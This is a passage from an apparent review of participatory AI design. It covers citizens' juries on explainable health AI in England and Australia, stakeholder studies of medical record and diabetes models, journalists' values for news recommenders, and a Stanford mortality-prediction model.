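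The organisers advertised mainly on a job website and had 451 applicants. They chose jurors who roughly matched the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and whose views on automated decisions had a similar spread to those in a national survey. An independent panel checked the materials for bias. Each juror received £500.

The jurors compared three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation that showed which factors mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. After hearing from witnesses and discussing the advantages of each system in small groups, the jurors voted on which one to use in each of four situations.

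| Use | System A (full explanation) | System B (partial explanation) | System C (no explanation, most accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors argued that a correct diagnosis saves lives and that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached it. They thought someone waiting for a kidney mainly needs to know there is a match, and that more accurate matching would waste fewer kidneys. Job applicants, however, could in their view use an explanation to do better next time, and the jurors doubted there was one best candidate for a system to find. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation might help an offender reform, and they worried more about biased data.

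Some jurors had doubts about System C even in medicine. If a machine is almost always right, doctors might follow it even when it is wrong. One juror asked who would be responsible for a fatal misdiagnosis. Another pointed out that transplant data come from people who were well enough to have a transplant, so a system trained on those data could favour patients who are already better off.

Doctors, by contrast, seem to want explainable AI. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred it, although nobody asked them how much accuracy they would give up for it. Doctors also have their own reason to want explanations, since they often have to answer for the decision.

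The jurors' preference assumes that a system's accuracy is known, which is hard to ensure in a hospital. The organisers told them how accurate each system was, and chose the figures to make the options clearly different. A hospital has to find out how accurate a system is for its own patients, and an explanation can help doctors notice when the system is wrong. Simple models are also sometimes as accurate as complex ones, so a hospital doesn't always have to give up accuracy to get an explanation.

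The choice of witnesses may also explain part of the difference between medicine and the other fields. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a kidney patient and from someone who supports people after a stroke. In the other two, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. However, hearing from people affected by the decisions would probably make explanations seem more important, not less.

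Thirty-six people are too few to estimate public opinion precisely. Even if they had been a random sample and had voted independently, 31 votes out of 36 would be consistent with support from about 71% to 94% of the public, which is still a clear majority. The votes on hiring are less reliable. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose System B, while the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems. The two juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators, so an organiser who had run only one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

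Van der Veer and colleagues recommend that rules about explanation differ by field. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, helped fund the juries and drew on their findings for its guidance to organisations.

### The conditions an Australian jury set

In 2023, a national jury in Australia had to write its own recommendations, rather than choose between prewritten options as the English jurors did. The organisers asked it under what circumstances, if any, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease.

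*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports that a specialist agency posted invitations to 6,000 randomly chosen households, and 109 eligible people (1.8%) responded. From these, the agency drew 30 jurors by a lottery designed to reflect the population's gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. It excluded people who worked in clinical jobs or on AI. The jurors spent 15 days online watching talks by four experts and sending them questions, then met for three days in Sydney. Two were too ill to travel, so 28 took part in the final deliberations.

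A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors. Fifteen recommendations passed, 13 of them unanimously. The jury wanted a national charter for AI in health care and an independent body to manage it, with a chair who had no ties to the health system or to investors. Developers would have to tell the regulator what a system is for, what data they trained it on, and what its flaws are. Health workers would need training before they used AI. Compulsory monitoring would cover misuse and harm as well as benefits. Patients would be able to refuse AI or hear about the alternatives. The jury also favoured open source software, partly because it didn't want private companies to own the technology.

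The jury's recommendation that comes closest to a measurable requirement is that an AI system must perform at least as well as current standard health care before it is approved. But the jury did not say which outcomes to compare. For example, a screening tool might find more cancers than doctors do but also wrongly flag more healthy people, and the jury's standard doesn't settle whether that is better.

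The two recommendations that were not unanimous both concerned fairness. The jury called access to AI in health care a universal right of all Australians, but two jurors were concerned about extending such rights beyond citizens and residents. One juror objected to making diverse training data mandatory, because a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better. Carter and colleagues note that this juror shared the others' aim of health equity and disagreed only about how to reach it.

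The experts had talked about detecting and diagnosing disease, but many of the recommendations cover health care in general. Carter, Aquino and Carolan (2024) explain in *Supplementary methods and results* that the lead facilitator chose to support the jurors in writing them that way. The organisers' invitation may also have influenced the content before the first meeting. It described some benefits of AI and warned that AI makes mistakes, often fails people who already miss out on health care, and can cause health workers to lose skills. The jurors discussed all three worries. These are common, so the jurors might have raised them anyway, but nobody can tell from a single jury.

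### How well did the jury work?

Frost, Aquino and colleagues later evaluated the Australian process in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (2026). They used their own checklist, the Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement framework (C-JuRI), which builds on OECD criteria. Evaluators check its 77 items against questionnaires, transcripts and planning documents. The jury met 67 items, though the evaluators saw room for improvement on 11 of those.

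The share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, and in the transcripts they give reasons and weigh trade-offs. All of them felt that the group respected their opinions, but nearly a third thought they had too little time. Three did not think everyone had an equal opportunity to speak, and six said that some jurors talked more than others. The evaluators also thought the organisers should have involved more policymakers, especially ones with the power to act on the recommendations.

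The jury failed three items, all to do with the organisers' openness. The organisers did not publish the names of the advisers who had influenced the design, tell the jurors who had chosen the evidence, or publicly declare those people's conflicts of interest. The four experts who gave the talks were also among the study's authors.

One item did not apply, and the other six were survey questions that the evaluators thought of too late to ask. The evaluators would have asked jurors, among other things, whether the jury's question was biased, whether the facilitators had tried to influence them, and whether observers had interfered. Three of the four evaluators had also helped to run the jury, and the fourth worked at the same research centre. Frost and colleagues suggest that future evaluations include an independent observer.

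A second Australian jury would have helped, given how differently juries in Manchester and Coventry voted on hiring. The closest equivalent is a jury of 24 people that met in Ireland in late 2024. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), the jury made 25 recommendations, called for strong regulation, and held that AI in health care should always work alongside humans. *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, by Frost, Aquino and colleagues, reports that Australians in discussion groups also gave conditional support. They opposed AI that would limit contact between patients and doctors or take decisions away from health professionals.

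This is consistent with the English votes for a system that gives no explanations. Those jurors were willing to do without an account of how the software works, but they still saw it as a doctor's job to tell patients about a kidney match and answer their questions.

### What patient records leave out

The Australian jury made a sensible but general request for representative training data. People who work with particular records, or appear in them, can say what is wrong with those records. The Dutch project LEAPfROG plans to use medical records to work out when a drug has damaged a patient's kidneys. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2026) combined a review of 25 publications with two three-hour workshops, which had 17 and 13 participants. Participants included nine AI engineers or experts in medical informatics,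 two patients from a kidney association, two representatives of that association, and doctors, pharmacists, ethicists and data protection officers.

Doctors write records to treat patients, and the participants explained why this causes problems for a model. The antibiotic vancomycin can injure the kidneys, but a doctor may knowingly give it to someone with sepsis because it could save their life. A model given only the drug and the injury would miss that reasoning. Doctors may also omit a common, well-known side effect or describe it only briefly. A general practitioner said that recording side effects could take up to 30 minutes, and one patient's doctor still preferred pen and paper.

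Suppose a drug injures the kidneys of 100 patients, and their doctors name it as the cause in 60 of the records. A model that uses those notes as its training target will learn that the drug did not cause the other 40 injuries. If doctors are least likely to write down the best-known side effects, the model will underestimate those effects in particular, and more records of the same kind won't correct the error.

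The participants also noted that a 61% probability that an antibiotic caused an injury might matter a great deal for one patient and hardly at all for another. In the threshold formula *F* / (*F* + *M*), the harm of a false alarm (*F*) and the harm of a miss (*M*) both vary from patient to patient, so no single threshold suits everyone. For this reason, the participants wanted the model to support a doctor's judgement, and they suggested linking its results to guidelines and research.

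Some participants proposed letting patients decide whether researchers may reuse their records, and which parts. Others worried about burdening patients with repeated requests for consent, especially for research that offers them no clear benefit. Friedman and colleagues had found much the same problem with cookies. Participants also feared that insurers or private companies would use the data without permission. They suggested secure research environments, removing or disguising patients' identities, and letting the organisations that supply the data audit what researchers do with it.

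Their most basic request was for hospitals, researchers, patients and others to agree on why they are reusing the data. This request was about the project's goal, and it came after the project had chosen kidney injury as its subject.

LEAPfROG used the guidance ethics approach, which explores differences of opinion and does not try to reach consensus. The workshops are therefore better evidence of which problems exist than of how many people share a view. Maris and colleagues note that the second workshop's themes matched the published literature, but they had presented their findings from that literature to the participants, so some agreement was likely.

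### What should a prediction be for?

Patients can still have a say in the goal after developers have chosen what to predict. *Stakeholder perspectives on machine learning models predicting diabetic foot ulcers and amputations* (ten Klooster, Kelders and colleagues, 2026) concerns two models that would predict these outcomes in people with diabetes. The researchers interviewed five patients, two health workers, and four experts in areas such as data management and engineering.

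The interviews produced four possible uses for the same predictions, each with a different goal. The predictions could be used to inform patients about their risk and how to reduce it, warn staff of acute danger, help doctors decide on treatment, or give high-risk patients more appointments and low-risk patients fewer. One patient wanted to know early enough to change something, such as their diet, but a hospital could use the models to schedule appointments efficiently without telling that patient the result.

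The researchers also identified 13 values, and patients and professionals emphasised different ones. Four of the five patients said news of a higher risk should be delivered reassuringly, and four wanted the information in an app they already used. Two of the experts brought up explainability, but none of the patients did. Three experts, but no patients, wanted a health worker to check a warning before the patient received it.

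The study included only five patients, who were asked a somewhat different set of questions, so it is weak evidence of a link with the English jurors, who also cared less about explanations than professionals do. The interviewers spoke to everyone alone, so the patients could not hear the experts' reasons and change their minds. Ten Klooster and colleagues call the values preliminary and say that someone still has to turn them into requirements.

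Much of the research stops at identifying values. Long, Novak and Walsh (2025), in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, looked for elements of value-sensitive design in work on health AI published between 2022 and January 2024. Of the 819 publications they found, nine qualified. Six of the nine mainly identified values, and only two analysed the context of use and worked on a prototype. Long and colleagues searched only PubMed, a medical database, so they probably missed some projects that computer scientists published elsewhere.

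Trust was the most common value in the nine studies, and in several it meant whether doctors would trust the tool. Knowing whether they would is useful to anyone who wants doctors to adopt a product, but it doesn't settle what the product should achieve. Few of the studies dealt with values that concern a whole organisation or society, such as justice.

A Danish project on a phone app that tracks people with dementia went further than most by holding workshops in which 41 people, including people with dementia, relatives, care staff and AI experts, worked out which values should guide the design. Their list included safety and privacy, which conflict in an app that follows someone's movements. Another of the nine studies, on a model that predicts death so that doctors can start planning care with the patient, used such conflicts to decide what the designers should look at next.

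### What staff workshops and juries can each establish

A staff workshop is good at finding what could go wrong with a particular system. It needs people who know that patients from villages arrive later and sicker, as one VALIDATE participant did, or that a doctor may not bother to record an obvious side effect. It also takes less work than a jury. VALIDATE took four hours of each participant's time, whereas the Australian jurors each worked for at least 24 hours and needed a team of six researchers. Staff workshops fit the instrumental argument for participation, and their results don't have to represent anybody to be useful.

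But staff can't give permission on the public's behalf. They also have their own interests, which probably explains why preventing lawsuits was on VALIDATE's list. People whose job is to build a system are unlikely to conclude that nobody should build it. The Australian jurors could have said so, because their question included the words "if any", but they set conditions instead. Their answer gives a health minister some evidence that informed members of the public would accept AI in diagnosis under those conditions, though one jury is weak evidence of how many people would agree.

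Juries are less useful to a developer, who can't build anything from a request for fairness and accountability. The VALIDATE teams wrote about disability scores and storage practices because they had a specific tool in mind and their format required something measurable. The English jurors gave definite answers, but only because the organisers had reduced the problem to three systems with fixed levels of accuracy.

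The Australian jury set a minimum standard but didn't say how to measure whether a tool meets it. VALIDATE's staff proposed a measure, though they left open what result would be good enough. Together, the two answers come close to a test. In a randomised trial, stroke patients whose doctors use the tool should end up no more disabled than patients who receive the usual care. No trial can show that two groups do exactly equally well, so someone has to decide how large a difference can be ignored. Stroke patients would be the obvious people to ask, but VALIDATE included none, and a jury drawn from the general public will have very few.

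## What have journalists asked of systems that rank and write news?

Some machine learning systems in news, called recommenders, choose which stories each reader sees and in what order. Others help produce the stories by finding topics, checking facts or writing text. A newspaper can change its own recommender, but many people find news through search engines and social media. Journalists who want those platforms to rank stories differently have to persuade companies outside journalism.

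### Three panels on what to rank highly

NewsQ, a project at the City University of New York's journalism school, tried to work out what journalists should ask platform companies for. *Journalistic Values and Expertise in Platform News Distribution* (Sehat, 2022) describes three panels that met in 2020, one each on local news, opinion, and science and health. Journalists and platform representatives looked for shared definitions of journalistic values that could inform ranking. Connie Moon Sehat directed NewsQ, so this is an organiser's account.

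The Online News Association's session announcement, *How should news algorithms work?*, gives NewsQ's reasons for starting with definitions. Experienced journalists often disagree about quality because it depends on the context, but ranking software needs specific rules. For instance, original reporting might deserve more weight in science news than in news of a disaster, when readers mainly need to know which roads are open.

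"Local" can be hard to define. Suppose a feed for one city has ten stories. Eight are about the city, but reporters who work there wrote only three of them. If a local story is any story about the city, the feed is 80% local and needs little work, but if a local journalist has to have written it, the feed is only 30% local.

The local panel's view was closer to the second definition. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *NewsQ Releases Opinion Journalism Recommendations With Ethics Center Input*, Sehat reports that the panellists wanted local feeds to include stories from local journalists and meet the needs of local communities. Google News did not work that way at the time. In an audit described in Good Authority's *How Google is hurting local news*, richer outlets with larger readerships were more likely to appear in the results, and local outlets rarely ranked high. People in places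 with many local outlets were no more likely to see one in their results than people in places with none.

The panels also assessed what existing news products showed their users. Sehat said those results differed greatly from the panellists' judgements because they reflected different basic definitions of what news is for.

The opinion panel left the fullest record. The Markkula Center, an ethics institute at Santa Clara University, lists seven members. Five came from newspapers and magazines such as the *Dallas Morning News* and *New York Magazine*, and the other two were a software engineer at Google and Subramaniam Vincent, who directs the centre's journalism work. The panel met six times between June and October 2020. Vincent and Patricia Lopez, an editorial writer at the Minneapolis *Star Tribune*, then wrote up the recommendations.

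Opinion has its own pages in a printed newspaper, but in a feed it appears next to news reports, and on social media next to rumours and conspiracy theories as well. The panel thought opinion journalism should give readers a range of views based on evidence. It called on publishers and platforms to distinguish opinion clearly from news, mainly by labelling it.

The members' paper has a heading for issues they couldn't settle. These apparently include how to label articles more finely than "news" or "opinion", how to use metadata (the machine-readable description that a publisher attaches to an article), and when a platform should exclude something altogether. An engineer would need answers to all of these. For example, the software has to label a reporter's analysis of the budget even if it ends by calling the budget reckless.

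Lopez and Vincent discussed the problem again at the International Symposium on Online Journalism (ISOJ), according to ISOJ's *Opinion journalists show how publications and platforms can work to distinguish news* (2021). One suggestion was that platforms prioritize labeled articles. A ranking system could easily follow this rule, but it would promote labeled articles regardless of their quality, and a conspiracy site can add labels too. Vincent warned that platforms won't be able to tell good opinion journalism from terrible unless publishers work out the difference first. Journalists have no standard way to decide which disputes are legitimate, although some, such as whether the Earth is flat, clearly are not.

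Sehat summarises the science and health panel more vaguely, writing that products should carry stories that fit the missions of science and health journalism. Which stories fit probably depends on who is on the panel. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020) compared how three journalists and three scientists explained their credibility ratings for 50 articles. The journalists mostly cited the publication's reputation, while the scientists used several criteria. Six people can't represent two professions, but the difference matters for ranking because a rule based on reputation would probably favour large national outlets, which the local panel wanted to change.

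The companies could still decide whether to use any of this advice. In *Journalistic Values and Expertise in Platform News Distribution*, Sehat describes joint definitions as a softer form of governance over algorithms and notes that the technology companies don't regard themselves as news publishers. Having a Google engineer on the panel may have made the advice more practical but did not commit Google to following it.

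### Asking platforms to publish their own rules

In late 2021, Vincent's programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics invited managers from search and social media companies, and people from journalism and AI ethics organisations, to online roundtables. The centre drafted a statement the next summer and released it for public comment that October as *News Distribution Ethics Recommendations, 2022* (2022).

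The statement says that citizens have a right to take part in public debate with reliable information and without coercion. It says that distributors can do harm when they give disinformation a wide audience or amplify a controversy that has no basis in fact. It adds that they have obligations to democratic debate, which could include drawing attention to lasting problems such as housing and to people the news has historically left out.

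The centre's first principle is transparency. It doesn't ask developers to turn that last idea into a ranking rule, such as one that would move stories about housing up the page. It argues that nobody can recommend how news distribution should work without a way to measure how it works now, so it recommends six sets of disclosures.

The centre says platforms should disclose how they define "news", how a site gains the status of a news publisher, whether they define who is a journalist, and how they detect opinion. They should also disclose where people choose or order stories by hand, under what policies, and which stories the platform made prominent with and without help from an algorithm. The centre also wants lists of publishers, including those whose work the platform recommended as news and those it suspended or stopped from earning money.

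Most of these requests are easy to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published its definition of news. The centre found existing examples for two of the six sets, from Google News, Twitter and a news service called The Factual, so some companies already do something similar. But disclosing everything on the list would not stop a platform from ranking a celebrity story above an election guide.

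The benefit therefore depends on what other people do with the information. The centre admits that ordinary users have neither the time nor the interest to study such data, and hopes that researchers, media literacy groups and watchdogs will do it for them. It recognises that people could use the lists to do harm, and leaves each platform to design its own safeguards. A company can therefore reasonably withhold some information, but it might use the same risk as an excuse to withhold more.

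### What newspaper staff want from their own recommenders

A newspaper with its own recommender can change it without a platform's permission, but its staff still have to agree on what they want. In *Safeguarding the Journalistic DNA*, Bastian, Helberger and Makhortykh (2021) interviewed 17 people in 2018 and 2019 at two newspapers that were designing or redesigning recommenders, the Dutch financial daily *Het Financieele Dagblad* and the Swiss *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. Ten were data scientists, product managers or researchers who study how readers use a product. The other seven were journalists, all at the Dutch paper.

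The interviewees first named the values they thought a recommender should follow, then chose the most important from 34 cards. The cards included traditional journalistic values, such as objectivity, and values that concern readers, such as privacy. Most interviewees, whatever their job, wanted the recommender to be easy to use.

Journalists and developers also wanted editors to be able to overrule the recommender. One journalist described an article about misconduct by the head of a large Dutch company. The facts were right and both sides had had their say, but the journalist expected publication to destroy the man's career. In print, editors could place such a story less prominently or leave out the large photograph. Readers often find these stories very interesting, so a recommender that learns from clicks would probably rank them at the top, and the journalist didn't see how it could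 take proportion into account. Some editors might disagree with the journalist and think that a powerful person's misconduct belongs on the front page.

Views also differed by job. The product managers, data scientists and user researchers saw giving readers articles that suited them personally as the reason to build a recommender. Journalists worried more about losing the broad mix of a newspaper, in which readers come across subjects they would not have looked for. One journalist said the most important thing about personalisation was "that it does not become too personal". The data scientists thought a newspaper could offer both personalisation and a broad mix.

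People with different jobs could choose the same value but mean different things by it. Data scientists connected trust with careful handling of readers' data, while user researchers connected it with transparency. Journalists and managers thought it depended mainly on the quality of the articles. Developers told only that "trust" was a shared value would have three possible things to work on.

The interviewees also disagreed about transparency, but on this question their views did not depend on their jobs. Some thought it was enough to tell readers that the selection was personalised. Others wanted to explain which data the newspaper used, why it had recommended a particular article, or why it used a recommender at all. One data scientist expected people to need less explanation as they got used to personalisation.

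The right balance can also change with the time of day or day of the week. A Dutch data scientist suggested that a reader might prefer depth to speed on a Saturday afternoon. A journalist feared that the algorithm would still learn to recommend long articles less, because fewer people read them. A fixed rule such as "prefer recent stories" would not address either point.

Few interviewees thought inclusiveness or social cohesion central to the design of recommenders, despite widespread fears that personalised news divides people. When journalists raised the Dutch newspaper's duty to give everyone an overview of what matters, a product owner there replied that it served "a very specific target group" and had no public role. That may be a fair description of a financial newspaper, though it would be odd for a public broadcaster.

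The interviews give good examples of what staff can disagree about, but they can't show how common each view is. The study included no Swiss journalists, so it is also hard to tell which views come from being a journalist and which from working at the Dutch paper. Bastian and colleagues interviewed people separately, so the staff didn't have to reach a decision together.

Once journalistic values have been built into a recommender, staff have to work with the result. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography of Swedish public radio, points out that researchers know more about how these values get into recommenders than about how the recommenders then change news work.

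### Tools that find and write stories

Journalists have more direct experience making stories than ranking them. For *AI should embody our values*, Komatsu, Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues (2020) interviewed 11 journalists in Britain with an average of 5.6 years' newsroom experience. Each journalist described one of their own stories, then chose the four or five values that had mattered most in making it. They could choose from 16 value cards or write their own.

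Nine of the 11 participants chose truth, eight originality and seven the public interest. Five chose credibility, four trust, three impartiality, three accountability and two transparency. Nobody chose privacy or independence. Komatsu and colleagues treat the counts as only a rough guide to importance.

The journalists then looked at four more cards, each describing an imagined AI tool. The Creativity Booster would suggest new angles from past stories, and the Newsworthiness Detector would find topics on social media. The Auto-visualizer would draw charts, and the Narrative Generator would find patterns in data and write them up. Komatsu and colleagues had added these cards after a trial with five journalism students, who could talk about values but struggled to relate them to AI. Most of the journalists hadn't used such tools either.

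The journalists thought AI could strengthen or weaken every value. The Newsworthiness Detector might save time, but one journalist pointed out that a topic people are already discussing is unlikely to be original. Another said that the people who most need a journalist to speak for them often have no voice, so reporters have to go and find them. A tool that looks for news on social media would miss these people.

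The discussion of truth was the most specific. A journalist called Michael (the names are pseudonyms) said that being right 90% of the time is "not good enough". But he accepted using AI to sort through thousands of doctors' records in an investigation into sexual misconduct, because reporters would read the records it picked out. This check works for false alarms, which take a reporter some time to read, but less well for misses, because nobody reads the records the software leaves out. Michael seemed aware of this, and said that journalists have to check what is missing as well as what is there.

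On another story, a data company supplied the figure 50,000 instead of 500. The AI system didn't detect the error and found what Michael called "patterns of the mistake". He caught the error because he knew the subject.

### Supporting a value and embodying it

Komatsu and colleagues use these interviews to distinguish between a tool that supports a value and one that embodies it. A tool supports impartiality if it helps journalists be impartial, for example by flagging one-sided articles. But if its developers trained it on biased examples, it will undermine the impartiality it is meant to support.

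To embody impartiality, the designers have to practise it in their own work. They would choose trustworthy training data, disclose what the data leave out, and tell journalists which sources a judgement is based on. Komatsu and colleagues think formal requirements alone may not achieve this, and want designers to "live by" journalistic values.

The distinction is useful because it draws attention to how a tool is made as well as what it does. But a newsroom can't test whether designers live by impartiality in the way it can test whether a tool flags one-sided articles. It would have to ask for specific things, such as a list of the training sources, which are again requirements. Komatsu and colleagues didn't build a tool, so their study can't show whether designers who adopted journalists' values would produce a better one.

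They advise against fact-checking tools that only give a verdict, because a single error can ruin a journalist's reputation. They suggest that a tool should also show its reasons and some alternative results, and leave the decision to the journalist. To help reporters find original stories, a tool could show how past stories connect and let reporters look for a gap, instead of giving them a finished idea.

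### From imagined tools to generative AI

Systems like the Narrative Generator are now easy to build, because language models can write fluent text about almost anything. The journalists' guesses in 2020 about what AI could do are out of date, but their worries about checking still apply. A language model given the figure 50,000 instead of the correct 500 may well write a clear and persuasive paragraph about the wrong number. One journalist had already noticed a temptation to trust a result more because an algorithm produced it, and good prose probably makes that temptation stronger.

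Researchers now consider writing and ranking together. *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design* (Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh, 2026) discusses how to build journalistic practices and values into algorithms for tasks from generating content to distributing it. A recommender usually shows articles that an editor has approved, so its value statement can concentrate on which ones to show and to whom. When a model writes for readers directly, the statement has to describe good writing. The encyclopedia's rules for its chatbot did so, but they mostly covered style and structure rather than how to establish that something is true.

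### Do professional codes make agreement easier?

Journalists have an advantage over many other groups because their profession has already written down much of what it values. Komatsu and colleagues took the 16 values on their cards from the codes of Reuters and the Associated Press and from a well-known book on journalism. The journalists found most of what they needed there and added only two cards, "flair" and "good read". The researchers concede that the cards may have narrowed the discussion, so this doesn't prove that the codes are complete. Still, a workshop of journalists could probably agree on a list of values within an hour.

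Agreeing on what the words mean would take much longer. One journalist thought celebrity news might interest the public but didn't serve the public interest, while another thought the two overlapped. A third said colleagues were still arguing about whether the royal family's activities were in the public interest. On impartiality, one wanted to avoid giving more space to one side, and another thought journalists probably shouldn't be impartial on some subjects, such as climate change. Mittelstadt found the same problem in AI principles, and a professional code doesn't remove it.

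Lopez and Vincent had similar trouble even after writing their recommendations together. At the symposium, Lopez advised news reporters not to express opinions on social media because doing so risks their credibility. Vincent thought reporters who are open about supporting democracy could condemn the attack on the US Capitol and keep their readers' trust.

Medicine has institutions, such as licensing boards, that can settle some disputes of this kind. Lopez noted that no single body regulates news outlets, and could only hope that those with clear labels would earn more trust. Journalists' codes also deal mainly with how to report a story. They have traditionally covered the privacy of people in the news, but a recommender also collects data about readers. This may be why none of Komatsu and colleagues' journalists chose privacy when discussing a story, while staff at the two newspapers took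 it seriously when discussing a recommender. The people who build recommenders may not be journalists, in which case a journalists' code doesn't bind them.

Komatsu and colleagues therefore suggest designing for the values of a single news organisation, even if that makes the tool less useful elsewhere. The encyclopedia partly supports this, since its few senior editors shared an employer and a house style and did agree on rules. But the argument about the royal family took place within one newsroom. A shared employer makes a dispute easier to settle, partly because an editor-in-chief can end it whether or not the journalists agree.

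### What readers could add

Journalists, platform staff and experts produced all these definitions and lists without involving readers. Sehat compares the NewsQ panels to a "minipublic", the political scientist Archon Fung's term for a small group that deliberates on public questions. The panels fit that description less well than a citizens' jury does, because their members were professionals, who can say what journalism should be but have no mandate from readers.

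Under the local panel's own definition, feeds should meet the needs of local communities, but journalists can only partly judge what those needs are. Residents might want more news about school places and bus routes than reporters find interesting to write, or prefer a good national report on their town to a poor local one.

Journalists also have a stake in how news is ranked. NewsQ hypothesised that ranking good journalism higher would make it more economically viable. A rule that favours local journalists could therefore help readers and bring income to local papers. The Scandinavian typesetters had the same conflict of interest when they specified tools that kept the work for skilled workers. The rule may still be right, but someone whose job isn't at stake should have a chance to question it.

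Newspaper staff spent much of their interviews guessing what readers want. Some doubted that readers cared how a recommender works or would use controls over it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Local audiences consuming news on social platforms are hungry for transparency* gives some reason to think readers do care how recommenders work. In 13 focus groups across four American cities, residents discussed their news habits, algorithms, local news and privacy. Even those who often got news through technology platforms did not consider the platforms news sources. Readers' interest in how recommenders work is compatible with the Markkula Center's view that users won't study data disclosures, because a person can want a short explanation of why a story appeared without wanting a list of suspended publishers.

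Readers might not side with the journalists. Many would open the story about the company head, and some would want it at the top of the page. But a reader who opened it might still think, after hearing the case for proportion, that it belonged further down. A newspaper could find out by showing a group of readers two versions of the page, letting them hear from an editor and a data scientist, and asking which version they would want everyone to see.

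## What faults do participants find in systems already in use?

A group that has written down what a system is for can check a working system against that statement. On the invented news site, residents and reporters wanted the front page to inform every voter about the candidates, and they could find four kinds of fault in it.

The training target may be wrong, as clicks are for this goal.

The model may also make errors that mostly affect certain people. If the site has rarely covered small parties, the model has little to learn from and may rank stories about their candidates too low.

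The workflow, meaning the steps people follow around the software, may cause problems. Perhaps editors can move the election guide up only after the page has been live for several hours, when most readers have already visited.

Finally, the system may serve a business interest that conflicts with the goal. The celebrity story brings in more advertising, so managers have a reason to keep the system predicting clicks even after someone points out the problem.

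These faults need different repairs. Developers have to retrain a model to change its target, but they can sometimes reduce errors with better data or a different threshold. A workflow can change without any change to the model. Engineering cannremove a conflict of interest, which journalists also face when they ask platform companies to rank news differently.

### A model that predicts who will die

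In July 2020, Stanford's hospital in California began using a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year. The hospital wanted its staff to do more advance care planning, in which seriously ill patients say what matters to them and staff record what care the patients would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 70% of Californians said they would prefer to die at home. Only 30% of deaths in 2009 happened at home.

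In *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2022), the model runs every 24 hours and flags high-risk patients on the patient list that doctors and other staff already use. Staff see the flag but not the number behind it. They are then supposed to hold the conversation using a written guide, and only doctors may discuss how long the patient might live. By January 2022 the model had flagged 2,627 of 11,881 hospital stays. In a test on past patients, 60% of those it flagged had died within the year.

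Researchers interviewed 17 people about the model, including its designers, clinicians who used it, administrators and patients. They looked for "values-collisions", decisions with ethical implications on which the interviewees disagreed, and found five.

One concern was how staff should use such a prediction in end-of-life care. Li and colleagues first planned for doctors and other staff to meet before anyone spoke to a flagged patient, but dropped the meeting because staff had too little time. Doctors at Stanford decide for themselves whether to tell a patient that software prompted the conversation. During a discussion of the model on the radio programme On Point's *Smarter health* in June 2022, two ethics scholars said they would want to know, while the presenter thought it might distract her from the next steps in her care.

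The interviewees also disagreed about who should receive the predictions. Li and colleagues wanted the whole care team to see the flag, because nurses and therapists had often felt unable to act when they disagreed with a doctor. This seems to have helped, since 42% of completed conversations included a contribution from someone who wasn't a doctor. But people outside the care team may also see a flag in a medical record. Glenn Cohen, a law professor on the radio programme, saw a big difference between the treating doctor seeing the prediction and an insurer seeing it.

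Another disagreement was about how to weigh benefits against harms. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues used a trial of palliative care consultations to estimate both for Stanford's hospital. They estimated that a conversation with a patient who needs one saves $8,472 in later care (*M*), after paying for the conversation, and that a conversation with a patient who doesn't need one wastes $3,324 (*F*). By the threshold formula *F* / (*F* + *M*), a conversation is then worthwhile when the chance that the patient needs it is above 28%.

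Jung and colleagues used money as their measure because the trial had recorded it, and they note that the method would also work with the amount of unwanted care avoided. The $3,324 figure doesn't include the fright of a patient who has no reason to expect such a conversation. Counting money also makes cheaper care look better even when the patient wanted the expensive treatment.

The interviewees also disagreed about whether the designers have a fiduciary duty to patients and clinicians, meaning they must put those people's interests first, as a doctor must for a patient. That duty would require the designers to object if the hospital began using the predictions to save money at patients' expense. Without it, they could leave the decision to the hospital.

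The hospital had interests of its own. According to Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting* (2023), the work began after the health system's leaders noticed in 2017 that more patients were dying in hospital than expected. When patients who would rather die at home do so, the hospital has fewer in-hospital deaths, so its interests and the patients' mostly coincide. They differ when a patient wants to stay in hospital and keep trying treatments.

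The remaining disagreement was about whether and how to protect early research from outside pressure such as news coverage. On Point called the model "the death predictor". Coverage like that could frighten patients or push a hospital to drop a useful tool before anyone has measured its effects. But by then the hospital had run the model on more than 11,000 people, who didn't know about it and so couldn't object.

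After the interviews, the design team set three priorities: to look for other ways to fit the model into the workflow, to make clear that using the predictions for anything other than advance care planning went beyond what the team had evaluated, and to shield the research from scrutiny until studies with measured outcomes were complete. The first two respond directly to what people had criticised. The third settles a disagreement in the way most convenient for the researchers, and some patients might have preferred an early public account that admitted what nobody yet knew. Seventeen interviews show that these disputes exist, but not how many patients or doctors would take each side.

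### What became of the model

The hospital kept using the system. In the pilot, the team set a target of completing conversations in only 10% of flagged stays, because the conversations take time and other work is more urgent. Staff met the target, but most flagged patients still had no conversation on record. Jung and colleagues had simulated this problem in advance. They found that 57% of hospital stays last three days or less, while arranging the conversation with a patient's family can take several days. Better predictions wouldn't help patients who go home before it can be arranged. The simulations suggested that following up after discharge would do more good than adding staff in the hospital.

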